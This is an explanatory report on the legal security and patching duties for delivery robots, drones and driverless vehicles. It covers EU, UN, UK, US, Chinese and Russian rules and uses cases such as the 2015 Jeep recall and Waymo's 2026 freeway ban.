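The maker of a delivery robot can check for itself whether the design and its own procedures meet the Act's requirements. It then files the technical evidence, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. Importers must confirm that a foreign maker has done this, and must not sell a product that they have reason to believe breaks the rules. This gives European authorities a company they can act against when a robot comes from China.

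The European Union applies stricter procedures to products it lists as "important" or "critical". Important products include routers, password managers, smart door locks, baby monitors and certain connected toys. Robots and drones are on neither list. A baby monitor may therefore need an outside examiner, at least if its maker has not fully followed an approved standard, while a 41-kilogram humanoid that walks through crowds does not need one under this Act. The robot's operating system is on the important list, but a machine does not fall under the stricter procedures just because it contains a listed component. The Commission can add new categories, and robots in public places look like a reasonable candidate.

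Because makers mostly assess their own products, inspections are important. Authorities must carry out coordinated checks of particular product types, and their inspectors may buy samples under a cover identity. A maker that breaks the main security requirements or its core duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also pull a product from the market, which could hurt a company with one successful robot more than a fine would.

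### Reporting attacks since September 2026

One part of the Act, its reporting duties, has applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe security incidents. A break-in at the server that distributes a maker's updates would be a severe incident if it could put malicious code into the robots.

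According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker that learns someone is using a flaw to seize its robots must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a patch or other corrective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The maker must also tell the affected users and explain what they can do. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

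The maker files each report once, on a shared online platform. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes what happens next. The report goes to a national incident response team, which passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. ENISA receives it at the same time. (Whether governments should hold such information at all is a separate dispute, which belongs with the rules on researchers.)

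This duty covers every product within the Act's scope, including robots sold years ago. But it applies only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the owner's permission. Researchers who take over their own robots are not malicious actors. On the public evidence, the wormable flaws in Unitree's robots would not have triggered a compulsory report, because nobody has documented a real-world attack using them. The authorities could still receive voluntary reports.

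### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses weaknesses in models more directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life.

Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other machines. The developer can use backup equipment, such as a second sensor, or a fail-safe plan, such as a controlled stop. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change how the system behaves. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data or ready-made model components. These measures must cover detection and response as well as prevention, which is sensible because nobody can fully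 remove the weakness.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes deliberate causes of a model's errors from natural ones, such as data that differ from the training data. If a patterned coat confuses a robot, the error is a cybersecurity problem if the pattern was printed to deceive the robot and a robustness problem if it was worn as fashion. The developer must address both kinds of problem. Article 15 of the Act sets no specific threshold for either, although the Commission must encourage work on benchmarks for accuracy and robustness.

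A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The maker still has to prove robustness separately.

Under the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use. Addleshaw Goddard lists road traffic among the critical infrastructure in this category, which covers AI used as a safety component in managing traffic. That could include a signal controller like the one Chen and colleagues disrupted with false reports. A patrol robot that identifies people at a distance by their faces can also be high-risk, and the Act separately restricts live identification by police in public places.

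A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or is itself such a product, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as a safety component if its developer intends it to prevent harm, as with software that triggers a safe stop, or if its failure may endanger people. Under the draft, such failures include misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions, so a delivery robot's perception model would easily qualify. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing about robots and other machines, point out that the guidelines create no new obligations.

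None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. If a developer has lawfully sold even one unit of a model by the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

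### The Machinery Regulation and protection against corruption

The omnibus also moved machinery into a group of products to which Article 15 does not apply directly, a bigger change for most ground robots than the delay. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on workplace safety in Europe, notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than eliminate them, but that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes.

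The Machinery Regulation has its own security requirements, which apply from 20 January 2027. Its section on "protection against corruption" covers changes to software, data or hardware that could make a machine dangerous. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and it must record any intervention in that software, legitimate or not.

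A separate provision requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazard. This is close to what Aliman and colleagues proposed. If it had applied to Laflamme's humanoid, the maker would have had to explain why someone who got in through the Wi-Fi setup software could switch off collision detection. The regulation's weakness is that it mainly governs the machine's condition when the maker sells it or puts it into service, and doesn't oblige the maker to supply patches for years afterwards.

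The regulation also requires a third-party assessment for some machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. A maker that trains its perception model in the factory and then freezes it can argue that nothing evolves after the sale. If authorities accept that argument, many delivery robots would avoid both the third-party assessment and the AI requirements due in 2028, since high-risk status depends on the same condition.

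### Britain and California

The United Kingdom requires much less but began earlier. Its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to connected consumer products since April 2024. Makers may not use one default password for every unit. They must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when people who report one can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates. They must also state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, but they choose its length, and the law imposes no general duty to fix reported flaws. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

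These rules suit cheap cameras and toys better than robots in the street. They don't cover a delivery robot sold only to businesses, but they do cover a robot dog sold to the public, including an identical one sold to a police force. Even so, the password rule would probably not have applied to Unitree's shared keys, because it does not treat cryptographic keys as passwords.

California's connected-device law, in force since January 2020, covers business and consumer products that can connect to the internet and have an internet or Bluetooth address. Makers must include "reasonable" security features appropriate to the device and designed to protect it from unauthorised access or modification. For a device that people can log into from outside its local network, a unique password, or one that the user must set before first use, normally satisfies the law. A broader reading of "reasonable"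 could cover shared encryption keys, but the word gives makers little guidance. California doesn't require a support period or a contact for researchers. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can sue to enforce the law.

The British and Californian rules would have cost makers very little, and they address one of the most common mistakes in connected devices. Neither would do much about a flaw that researchers discover two years after the sale.

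### Delivery robots and drones in their own laws

Many US states have passed laws on "personal delivery devices" since Virginia passed the first in 2017. They typically set a maximum speed and weight and require brakes, lights, an identification number and liability insurance, often of $100,000. Washington State's 2019 law also requires a person to control or monitor the robot. That comes closest to a rule on supervisory control, but it does not require the operator to secure that person's connection to the robot. As enacted, neither the Virginia nor the Washington statute required anyone to patch the robot or test it against attack, so a robot could comply with either and still accept a forged driving command. Other states have largely followed the same pattern.

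Drone law covers security more fully, at least in Europe. EU rules require drones in the C2 class, which weigh less than 4 kilograms, to have a data link protected against unauthorised access to the controls. Operators of flights that need authorisation because of their higher risk must also take measures against unlawful interference and unauthorised access. EU law therefore already places a security duty on operators of some autonomous machines, so the lack of one for sidewalk robots looks like a historical accident.

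In the United States, the basic federal rules for small drones focus on where, when and how people may fly them. The rule requiring drones to broadcast their identity also requires protection against tampering, but only for the identification function, not the steering. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed that companies flying drones beyond the pilot's sight adopt cybersecurity policies, which would bring American rules closer to European rules.

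### One delivery robot at three dates

Suppose a maker sells the six-wheeled delivery robot described earlier to a grocery company in the EU. The robot connects to the internet by radio, and it does not identify faces. The security rules that bind the maker depend heavily on the date of sale:

| Date of sale | Security rules in force | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Radio equipment rules; reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act | Explicit protection of the robot's controls against attack |
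| Late January 2027 | The same, plus the Machinery Regulation | A duty to supply patches for a set period |
| January 2028 | The full Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation | Requirements specific to AI, due by August 2028 |

Since August 2025, the radio equipment rules have required internet-connected radio devices to avoid harming networks and, where relevant, to protect personal data and guard against payment fraud. These rules help keep out intruders, but preventing collisions was not their main purpose. The older Machinery Directive also applies in December 2026, but it has no explicit section on deliberate corruption. Product liability may give the maker a further reason to fix flaws.

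Under EU product law, the rules that apply to a robot normally depend on when that particular unit first went on the market. A robot sold in January 2028 must therefore meet the Cyber Resilience Act even if the maker designed it in 2025, while an identical robot sold three months earlier need not. The AI Act's exemption instead covers every unit of a model once the developer has sold one.

Suppose the grocer replaces the perception model and adds a program that accepts driving commands from the grocer's website. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose. Adding a new way to send commands could well qualify. The Act's recitals exclude updates that only reduce risk, such as ordinary security patches.

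If the grocer sells or leases the modified robot to another company, it becomes the manufacturer under the Act and must meet the maker's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole robot if the change affects the security of the whole. But this rule applies only to someone who modifies a product and also supplies it to others. If the grocer keeps the robot for its own deliveries, the literal wording does not make it a manufacturer. The original maker still has to handle flaws in what it sold, but it would struggle to patch a perception model it has never seen.

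The Machinery Regulation is clearer here. A business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, even if it keeps the machine for its own use. The test is different, though, and covers changes that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk enough to require new protective measures. The grocer's website would probably meet that test if a forged command could drive the robot into someone, but a change that only exposed customers' addresses would not.

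### Operators and machines already on the street

The largest gap is that the Cyber Resilience Act obliges the maker to provide patches but does not oblige the company running the robots to install them. Automatic updates must normally be on by default where they are suitable, but the user can postpone them or turn them off. A fleet operator needs some of this freedom so that a robot doesn't restart while crossing a road, but it could also leave a known flaw unpatched for a year. The Act also makes the product's compliance conditional on users having installed the necessary updates, so a careless operator can weaken the case against the maker.

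The omnibus may widen this gap. The AI Act gives companies that use high-risk systems duties of their own, such as following the developer's instructions and monitoring how the system performs. Those duties now do not apply directly to machinery, and the Commission does not have to reflect them in the Machinery Regulation.

Other laws apply to some operators. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in certain sectors, including postal and courier services, to manage risks to their networks and handle vulnerabilities. It would probably cover a parcel company with a robot fleet, but might not cover a small start-up with thirty robots. It is unclear whether a grocer that delivers only its own goods counts as a courier.

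National governments can fill much of this gap without new EU legislation. The Cyber Resilience Act stops them from blocking the sale of compliant products, but it lets them add security requirements for using products for specific purposes, if the requirements are necessary and proportionate. A country or city could plausibly make a sidewalk permit conditional on installing critical patches within a set number of days, though it would need staff who could check compliance.

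The Act may not cover robots that a company builds for its own fleet. It applies when someone supplies a product for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company that builds a robot, keeps it and sells only deliveries may never supply it to anyone. The parts it buys from others would still be covered. The Machinery Regulation does cover machines that a company builds and puts into service for itself, but it contains no lasting duty to patch them.

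Robots sold before 11 December 2027 need to comply only with the reporting duty, unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. If a grocer buys a robot in November 2027 and runs it for eight years, it could still be on the street in 2035, and the Act would never have required its maker to patch it. The rule also gives owners a reason not to improve old robots, since a major upgrade could bring them under the full requirements. Some exemption was hard to avoid, because makers can't redesign hardware they sold years ago. But supplying patches to robots that can already receive them is a much smaller burden, and lawmakers could have treated it separately.

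Support can also end while the robot still works. The maker must announce the end date and, where feasible, display a notice when that date arrives. If the maker goes out of business, it must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, the users. Nobody has to take over the patching, and the Act does not require the operator to remove an unsupported robot from the pavement.

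## What must a driverless vehicle meet?

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars and lorries because the EU already applies a United Nations regulation to their security. No such regulation existed in July 2015, when two researchers took over a moving Jeep through its internet connection. That demonstration probably did more than any other to make vehicle regulators concerned about hacking.

### The Jeep recall

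Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, had spent a year studying internet-connected cars, according to Fortune (2015). Andy Greenberg, a reporter for the magazine Wired, drove a Jeep Cherokee along a highway in St. Louis while Miller and Valasek attacked it from miles away. PBS News Hour describes how they turned up the stereo, switched on the wipers and shut off the engine. They also showed they could affect the steering and brakes.

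An attacker could get into the car's systems through its radio, which had its own mobile-phone connection. The maker had accidentally left a communications port open, so the radio accepted commands from strangers. An attacker who had worked out how the car's other computers communicated could then reach them through the radio.

The maker already knew about the port. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, wrote in a chronology for the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that an outside firm had found it in January 2014 during a penetration test, a form of adversarial testing. Fiat Chrysler closed the port on new 2015 models from July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models got the patch only in July 2015, eighteen months after the test. No rule set a deadline for acting on the test result.

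Fiat Chrysler released the patch on 16 July. On 21 July, the day Wired published its article, NHTSA asked for a recall. On 23 July, the mobile network provider, Sprint, blocked the port nationwide, which removed the known long-range risk without any action by owners. Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles the same day, but described it as a precaution and still denied that the vulnerability was a legal "defect". The case therefore never settled whether a car that strangers can hack is legally defective.

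Patching the cars themselves took much longer. US-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, a government advisory, notes that owners received the new software on USB sticks in the post. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the maker's count of vehicles that it had repaired or found not to need repair:

| Date of report | Vehicles dealt with | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
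| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

The 99% figure is high, but it took two years to reach. Nobody is known to have used the flaw against an ordinary driver. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the regulator's review, reports 30 complaints that owners linked to hacking, 26 of them made after the Wired article. NHTSA confirmed none of them. The recall therefore shows how quickly a maker can patch a large fleet by post, but not how many attacks the patch prevented.

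### Regulation 155: auditing the company, then the car

UN Regulation No. 155 makes security a condition of type approval, which a maker must get from an authority before selling a vehicle model. The current text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree vehicle rules. It covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that contain at least one electronic control unit, whether or not a person drives them. A sidewalk robot doesn't fit any of these categories.

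The approval authority first audits the maker's "cyber security management system", meaning the procedures and responsibilities through which the maker finds and handles risks. The maker must show how it will test its vehicles, manage risks from suppliers, watch for attacks and keep its risk assessments up to date. It must also show that, when a vulnerability needs a response, it will deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe". If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

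The maker then assesses the risks to each vehicle type, including those from connections to outside systems. For a driverless taxi, these connections should include the fleet server and the link to remote operators. The regulation defines risk as possible harm to the organisation or to "an individual", which is broad enough to include a pedestrian.

Next, the maker protects the vehicle against the risks it has identified and tests whether the protection works. The authority, or a laboratory acting for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle of that type, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high. This test is narrower than a real attack because it is meant to confirm that the maker has installed the measures it documented. The examiner may therefore miss a way into the car that the maker overlooked. The authority must refuse approval if the maker ignored a threat on the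 regulation's list, tested too little or supplied too little information.

The maker's duties continue after the sale. It must monitor vehicles on the road, using their data and logs while respecting privacy, and report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. If the protections don't work, the authority can require a remedy. It can also withdraw the company's certificate, which puts at risk the approval of every model that depends on it. Withdrawal is a powerful threat, though an authority may hesitate to use it against a large employer.

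Under Regulation 155, Fiat Chrysler should have disclosed its open port in an annual report months before Wired wrote about it. An authority could also have argued that eighteen months was not a reasonable time to leave the older cars unpatched, but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days. The regulation contains versions of two of the three duties, patching and testing, but doesn't require makers to accept or answer reports from outside researchers.

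The manufacturer's monitoring duties last until no vehicle of the type remains in use, potentially far longer than the support period under the Cyber Resilience Act. But they depend on the manufacturer staying in business. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working party what happens to safety when a manufacturer closes and can't meet its post-sale duties, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

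### The list of threats

An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats in seven groups, with a required or recommended protection for most of them. The list includes many of the attacks described earlier, such as server break-ins, forged messages between vehicles, fake satellite-positioning signals, tampered updates and attempts to block a vehicle's updates.

Some of the listed protections are insufficient. To guard against false messages, a vehicle must verify that each message is authentic and unaltered, but the fabricated sensor data that Zhang and colleagues sent from a registered car would pass this check. The annex mentions comparing different sources of information only in its entries on falsified driving data, and only as something that "could" help. However, if a maker knows that the signature check is insufficient, the regulation requires it to take another appropriate measure.

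Another weakness in the wording is that makers "should" consider ways to detect malicious messages inside the vehicle's own network, such as those a compromised radio might send to the brakes. Most other protections are compulsory.

The annex covers interference with sensors and the replacement of sensor hardware, but it doesn't specifically mention adversarial examples, such as a patterned coat or an altered road sign. However, makers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and misleading a driverless car's perception model is clearly one. Zenzic's *Cyber Resilience*, a British legal report from 2022, notes that the approval rules require makers to assess and reduce risks without prescribing particular security technologies. This lets a regulation written in 2020 apply to newer machines, but leaves each authority to decide how much protection is enough.

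### Regulation 156: keeping track of updates

UN Regulation No. 156 covers updates to a vehicle's software after the vehicle has been approved. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation's aim is to ensure that the software complies, and continues to comply, with the type approval.

As with Regulation 155, the authority first audits the company, in this case its system for managing software updates. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the maker needs proof of what software each vehicle type is running, and must check whether an update changes anything the authority approved and, if so, go back to the authority. An identification number can link the approved functions to the software versions that carry them out.

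The maker must also protect the software update from tampering, make sure the vehicle has enough power to finish installing it, and tell the user about it. If the installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous version or go into a safe state. This matters more for a driverless taxi than for an ordinary car, because there is no driver to notice a half-installed braking program.

Regulation 156 controls how a manufacturer sends software updates but doesn't require it to send any. The duty to fix vulnerabilities comes from Regulation 155. The two could conflict when a patch changes an approved function such as emergency braking, because the manufacturer may need to fix the vulnerability quickly but also need the authority's agreement first. GSO (2024), the Gulf states' version of Regulation 156, confirms that the regulation applies to vehicles "that permit software updates", so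 it doesn't cover a vehicle that can't be updated.

### Where the UN rules apply and what they have changed

Both regulations entered into force internationally in January 2021, but they bind manufacturers only where a government applies them. The EU first applied them to new vehicle types in July 2022. According to *UN R155 compliance*, by the vehicle-security company VicOne, Regulation 155 has covered all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and new types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026. Japan and South Korea also have rules based on Regulation 155. The United States helped chair the group that drafted the regulations but does not apply them.

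Carmakers have stopped selling some models because of the regulation, which is the clearest evidence that it has a practical effect. Press reports in 2024, including Hogg (2024), described European makers dropping older cars because of the new rules. S&P Global Mobility checked nine models named in the press and confirmed that the rules had this effect on five: the Porsche Boxster, 718 Cayman and Macan and the Audi R8 and TT. It estimated that updating an existing model to comply could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. Withdrawing a model can be cheaper if it sells slowly or is due for replacement.

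These models disappeared even though older designs had an easier route to approval. If a maker could not have followed the certified procedures for a type approved before July 2024, it only had to show that it had adequately considered security during development. Porsche kept selling the petrol Macan in Britain, where the rule did not yet apply, as Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* reported.

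The withdrawals prove that the rule changed what carmakers sell, but they are poor evidence that it prevented attacks, because thousands of the withdrawn cars are still on the road and none of these accounts compares hacking before and after the rule. To find out whether it prevented attacks, someone would need to compare vulnerabilities, or actual intrusions, in similar cars approved with and without Regulation 155.

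It is also hard to tell how evenly authorities apply the rules. A maker can seek approval from one country's authority, and other countries that apply the regulation normally accept that approval. A lenient authority could therefore weaken security well beyond its own borders. To guard against this, each authority must upload its assessment methods to a shared database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. Other authorities can comment, and a UN working party settles disagreements by agreeing on a common interpretation.

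That process has not produced complete trust. GlobalAutoRegs records that several delegations in the working party opposed automatic recognition of other countries' management-system certificates, while industry representatives saw cases where it might help. The delegations' objection is understandable, since judging a company's procedures depends more on the auditor than measuring a braking distance does, but it does not prove that any particular authority has been too lenient.

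### China, Britain and Russia

China has similar mandatory standards, GB 44495-2024 on vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 on software updates. They have applied to new models since January 2026 and will apply to previously approved models from January 2028. Like the UN regulations, they cover both the company's management system and the vehicle. The main difference is that the Chinese cybersecurity standard also sets technical requirements and the test methods for checking them. This should make results more consistent between laboratories, but makers can prepare for published tests, which don't cover every method an attacker could use.

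China's newer rules on automated driving, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, mostly concern a different danger. Avto-magazin's *Nova zakonodaja začne veljati čez slabo leto* (2026) reports that if a car has a driver, they must be able to take over at once, and the car must monitor whether they are ready. Makers must also define safe procedures for switching automated driving on and off, and explain the system's limits to buyers. The rules, which followed a fatal crash in 2025, also cover robotaxis. In June 2026 China also backed the first UN rules for fully autonomous vehicles.

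Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets requirements beyond type approval. Before a vehicle may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. That company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. If a vehicle travels with nobody on board who is responsible for it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government can require improvements, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

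This arrangement suits driverless taxis because one company may build the car, another may build the driving system, and a third may run the fleet. UN experts have had to discuss how Regulation 155 applies when several companies build a vehicle in stages. The British Act leaves much of the security detail to later regulations, so how well it protects vehicles from hackers will depend on what those regulations contain. The government has planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

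Russia's government sent its own bill on driverless vehicles to parliament on 13 November 2026. Коммерсантъ's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму проект о регулировании движения беспилотных авто* (2026) reports that it covers automation levels 3 to 5, from cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over to cars that need no driver anywhere. Белкин (2026), in *В Госдуму внесен проект закона о движении беспилотных автомобилей*, writes that makers and the operators who support vehicles remotely would both have duties covering maintenance and software updates. The newspaper Izvestia reported before the filing that the bill would also require onboard recorders and protection against cyberattacks.

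Giving remote operators duties on updates would help close a gap in the Cyber Resilience Act. According to *Беспилотные автомобили оснастят защитой от хакеров и «чёрными ящиками»* (Сергеева, 2026), responsibility for a crash would depend on its cause and could fall on the owner, the maker, the software developer, the service centre or the remote operator. The law could take effect in 2027. "Protection against cyberattacks" could mean anything from a signed declaration to a demanding test, so the law's effect will depend on detailed rules.

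### American recalls and bills

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 155. Makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which sets security requirements for a car's software. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The Commerce Department bans certain connected-car technology linked to China or Russia, but the ban is based on where the technology comes from, not how secure it is.

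NHTSA's main power is the recall. If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, the maker must tell owners and fix it for free. NHTSA said in 2016 guidance that a vulnerability giving remote access to critical systems such as the brakes could count as a defect, even if nobody had exploited it. A maker that repeats Fiat Chrysler's argument now takes a greater risk. But a recall starts only once someone knows about a flaw, and federal law doesn't require the maker to look for one.

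Congress has considered going further. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred the sale of automated vehicles unless the maker had a written cybersecurity plan. The plan would have had to explain how the maker would detect and respond to attacks and limit access to the driving system. The Senate did not pass the bill. A bill of the same name, introduced in 2026, centres on a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the road. A safety case would help against hackers only if it had to cover deliberate attacks as well as ordinary crashes.

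### California's permits and Waymo's freeway ban

States can decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads, and California does this with permits. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test without a driver and another to deploy its vehicles to the public. To get a deployment permit, it must certify that its vehicles meet current industry standards for resisting, detecting and responding to cyberattacks, intrusions and false commands. This requirement is binding, but the company vouches for its own compliance with standards set by the industry.

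A taxi service also needs approval from California's Public Utilities Commission. In January 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, asked to expand to more of the state and to use a new vehicle. The commission approved the request on 14 August (CPUC, 2026).

The DMV can withdraw permission much faster, as it did in November 2026 in a case that did not involve hacking. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction-zone incident involved no injuries or collisions,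 according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

The ban came only six days after the construction incident. It was narrow, since Waymo could keep carrying passengers on city streets, but it led the company to pause all its freeway rides outside California too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the two Californian areas.

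The six days are less impressive given that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that it began restoring them on 29 July. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents involving closed construction zones before the company recalled about 4,000 vehicles. The problem continued after the recall, and the permit let the DMV stop the risky activity without first proving a legal defect, while Waymo worked on another fix.

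In October 2023 the California DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless car company, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. According to a California State Assembly paper, the suspension covered both Cruise's deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

The DMV could use the same power against a fleet with a dangerous unpatched flaw, but it would have to know about the flaw. A car in a construction zone is easy to see, and a driver filmed the Waymo passing the patrol cars. A stolen server password may leave no sign on the street, which is a reason to combine permits with compulsory reports like those under Regulation 155. A permit condition also relies on the company to keep its cars off the freeway. If an attacker controlled the fleet server, suspending the permit would not stop the cars. The DMV could still keep the fleet off the road afterwards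 until the company showed that the patch worked.

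## Should makers be obliged to patch, how fast and for how long?

A regulator can keep a fleet off the road until a patch works, but usually only the maker can write the patch. Maurushat and Nguyen (2022) argue in *The legal obligation to provide timely security patching and automatic updates* that the law should oblige makers to provide patches. Their paper is about Australia and mostly covers phones, browsers and office software. They propose that makers support each product for a fixed period, perhaps five years, release security updates at least monthly, and set updates to install automatically unless the user opts out.

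### Has self-regulation failed?

Their argument depends on the premise that companies will not patch reliably unless the law makes them. As evidence, they point out that in 2022 criminals were still routinely using flaws that had been public since 2019. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because attackers often use old flaws that users could have fixed by installing a patch the maker released long ago. A duty to write patches would not help in those cases, but automatic installation might.

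A patch for the web software used by Cupid Media, an online dating company, came out on 16 January 2013. Attackers broke in on 18 January and reached the accounts of about 254,000 Australians. Cupid had not received the developer's usual alert, and found and installed the patch only on 21 January. An automatic update could have fixed the flaw two days before the break-in.

Maurushat and Nguyen surveyed popular software and found that most of the browsers they checked, including Safari, Edge and Firefox, updated themselves by default although no law required it. Some smaller browsers did not, and Android phones varied by maker. Maurushat and Nguyen suspect that some phone makers have little reason to patch old models because they would rather sell new ones. A robot maker may have even less reason, since the people at risk on the pavement are not its customers.

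General law has not reliably obliged makers to patch. The Dutch Consumers' Association sued Samsung in 2016, demanding patches for four years after a phone's launch and within a month of Google releasing them. The District Court of The Hague rejected the claim in 2018. Nobody disputed that Samsung had to act adequately against security risks, but the association had not proved that the delays put users in real danger. Samsung also argued, without contradiction, that no official professional standard for updates existed. A statute could set such a standard, so that each claimant would not have to prove what counts as too slow.

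Fiat Chrysler's eighteen-month delay in patching older Jeeps is better evidence that machines that move need regulation than anything in the Australian paper. But it is only one case, and nobody has measured how quickly robot makers in general patch when the law doesn't require it.

Maurushat and Nguyen raise a difficulty with their own proposal. When a serious flaw appeared in Log4j, a free logging program, in December 2021, millions of systems contained it but no single company was responsible for it. Robots also contain a lot of free software, but a company sells the finished robot, and the law can make that company responsible for fixing it, whoever wrote the code.

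### From a report to a patched robot

Suppose a researcher reports that the delivery robot accepts a forged driving command. The maker and operator then have seven things to do:

1. Confirm the flaw by reproducing it, and find out which models and software versions have it.
2. Write the fix, here a check of the operator's digital signature.
3. Retest the robot for safety. If the new check delays a stop command by half a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 75 centimetres.
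4. Sign the update, so that robots can recognise it as the maker's.
5. Distribute it, starting with a few robots.
6. Install it when each robot is somewhere safe.
7. Verify that every robot runs the new version and now rejects the forged command.

Writing the code is only part of patching a flaw. *Talos* (2017) found that patches took about a month and a half on average after a flaw was disclosed, and divided the work into assessing the flaw, constructing the patch and checking that nothing else had broken. AI has since made patches easier to construct. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in standard benchmarks, where "plausible" means that the patch stops the known attack and passes the software's existing tests.

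Sistany argues that cheaper patch-writing won't speed up repair much, because the expensive parts are judging side effects, adapting the fix to older versions, scheduling the release and getting customers to upgrade. The article doesn't measure these costs, and no published breakdown settles the question. The argument seems likely to hold for robots, since some tests, such as braking on a wet pavement, still have to be done physically.

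Installation can be delayed even after the maker releases a patch. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) traced 132 delayed patching tasks at two healthcare organisations and found technical, human and organisational causes. Machines that control physical processes are even harder to patch. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) notes that industrial plants need extensive planning, downtime and rigorous retesting to patch safely.

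### Servers, firmware and machines in traffic

A fix on the maker's server can protect a whole fleet within minutes because the maker changes one program on computers it controls. Unitree blocked Laflamme's demonstration this way in July 2026, but the robots' firmware update came only in September. Firmware has to work on every hardware version and reach each robot separately. Some robots will be switched off, out of range or in storage, and some owners will postpone the update.

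A server fix only works if the attack has to pass through the server, and UniPwn's attack went over Bluetooth instead. A single legal deadline for server and firmware fixes would be too long for servers and perhaps impossible to meet for some firmware.

A machine can't safely restart its braking computer in traffic, so before it installs a patch, it should finish its trip, park or dock, apply its brakes and report to the fleet server that it is out of service. It should also check that it has enough power, that the signature is valid, and that the update is not an old version with a known flaw. Ideally, it installs the new software alongside the old, restarts, and tests its sensors, steering and brakes. If a test fails, it goes back to the old version, as UN Regulation 156 allows for vehicles, and stays parked if that version is too dangerous to run.

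An operator whose delivery robots dock every night could normally install an urgent patch within a day of receiving it, and could recall the robots sooner if attackers were already using the flaw.

### Updates that break or betray the machine

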